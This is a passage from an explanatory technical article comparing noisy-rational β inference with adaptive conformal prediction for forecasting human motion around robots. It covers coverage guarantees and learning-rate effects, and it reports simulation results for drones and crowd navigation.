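| Forecast at β = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| What she does | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A step toward the goal and a sideways step form the smallest set of actions with a forecast probability of at least 90%. Their combined forecast is 91%, but she takes one of them only 80% of the time. Watching her for longer makes the robot more certain that β is 1 but doesn't eliminate this difference. A finer list of β values wouldn't help, because the best-fitting β is 1.06 and its forecast is nearly the same. A reset would shift some belief to β = 0.1, but this would also raise the forecast probability of sideways steps.

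The regions can also be too wide. If she always steps sideways toward an unknown goal, the robot becomes nearly certain that β is 0.1. At that value, the region must include all three actions to reach 90% probability, so it contains her every time, even though a correct forecast would include only one action. High confidence in a value of β doesn't indicate whether the regions are too narrow or too wide.

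### Resizing regions from recent errors

*Conformal prediction* starts from the errors themselves. It works with any predictor and doesn't need to know why a forecast was wrong. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball, uses the basic version. Engineers collect n past prediction errors, in metres, from recorded or simulated movements. If they accept a miss rate of α, they draw a circle around each new prediction, with a radius equal to this error:

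the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and a miss rate of 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones, the circle contains the person at least 90% of the time, however her movements are distributed.

This guarantee applies to one moment in the forecast. To cover six moments at once with 90% probability, *Safe-Ballbot* would divide the 10% miss rate among them, which leaves 1.7% for each. With 99 recorded errors, the radius at each moment is then the largest of those errors.

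The assumption about ranks fails when people start to behave differently from those in the recordings, which is also when β is supposed to fall. *Adaptive conformal prediction* therefore changes the radius during the interaction. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, keep a working miss rate αₜ and update it after each observation:

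αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is the learning rate. The robot uses the working rate instead of α to pick the radius from its list of past errors.

With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the robot has recorded 99 past errors, one miss moves the radius from the 90th smallest error to the 95th, and a second moves it to the 99th. A third takes the working rate below zero, which would make the region infinite, but Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest physically possible error. A few misses in a row can therefore widen the region to the worst case, whereas a fall in β doesn't do this for the straight walker.

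However, the robot can't score a forecast until the forecast moment arrives. If it predicts three seconds ahead, it can't detect its first miss until three seconds later, whereas a β filter can respond to the next movement. Dixit and colleagues substitute the latest errors they can measure for the ones they can't yet know, and acknowledge that the two may follow different distributions. Their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead.

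### What the guarantee means for a short encounter

For those one-step forecasts, Dixit and colleagues show that the average coverage over T updates is at least:

1 − α − (α₀ + γ) / (Tγ)

α₀ is the working miss rate at the start. The last term shrinks toward zero as T grows, so coverage approaches or exceeds the target in the long run, even if the person changes her behaviour. A similar upper bound keeps the regions from being too large forever. But a person crosses the drone's room in about 37 updates at ten a second. With a target of 90% and α₀ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is:

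| Learning rate γ | After 37 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 87.9% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 89.7% |
| 0.13 | 85% | 89.8% |

These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much better. Still, at γ = 0.05 the guarantee allows six misses in one crossing, and all six could occur in the half second or so when the person turns toward the drone. A higher learning rate raises the guaranteed minimum coverage but makes the size of the regions fluctuate more.

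Dixit and colleagues saw the effect of such jumps when they simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of two target failure rates. The planner found a feasible path in 81% to 84% of them, compared with 87% to 98% for two other ways of estimating uncertainty. When it found one, it avoided the frisbee at least 99.2% of the time and passed much closer than the other methods. Their guarantee of safe planning assumes that a feasible path always exists, so it didn't apply to the remaining simulations. In a test on a double pendulum, the regions were meant to contain the true position 90% of the time but did so about 98% to 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

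### Coverage in a moving crowd

Later work has applied these methods to people. *CoCoNav* (2026) limits the long-run miss rate with a controller that responds to both the latest error and the accumulated errors. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reports coverage, area and collisions separately, unlike the β studies.

They simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians in an area 12 metres square. Instead of changing a working miss rate, their method enlarges the region directly after a miss and shrinks it after a hit. It also replaces the usual circle with an ellipse, which it stretches in the direction of past errors. In one test, pedestrians crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second, much faster than in training. With a target of 90%, the regions for the next step performed as follows:

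| Time into the simulation | Coverage, circles | Coverage, ellipses | Area, circles | Area, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88.0% | 88.4% | 0.10 m² | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52.3% | 74.0% | 1.07 m² | 0.56 m² |
| 20 s | 91.4% | 89.7% | 2.06 m² | 0.45 m² |

Both methods eventually returned to roughly 90% coverage, but at ten seconds the circles missed pedestrians almost half the time. The later recovery would not have helped someone who passed the robot at that point. Li and colleagues limited the radius to 1 metre, which removes the formal guarantee. The limit may not explain the whole drop. The circles probably also grew too slowly, since the average circle at ten seconds had only a third of the area that the limit allowed.

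In both crowd scenarios that Li and colleagues measured, the ellipses had better average coverage than the circles with 60% less area, so the circles' extra width in the wrong direction added little coverage. The robot with ellipses collided in 21.4% of the crossing simulations, compared with 25.5% for an otherwise identical robot with circles. These collisions occurred even though coverage in those simulations averaged about 80%.

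Neither group compared its method with β inference. Dixit and colleagues class Fisac and colleagues' approach among methods that quantify uncertainty heuristically, because such methods rely on assumptions about people. Researchers could compare the two approaches on Fisac and colleagues' recordings by measuring, at each forecast time, how often the predicted region contains the person and how large it is, especially just after people turned.

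A robot could also combine the two methods, using the noisy-rational model to make the forecast and adaptive conformal prediction to resize the forecast's regions. For the straight walker, a circular region would need a radius of 9 metres to include her. An ellipse could include her while covering less floor, but it would extend as far behind her starting point as ahead of it, because neither method infers that she has a destination.
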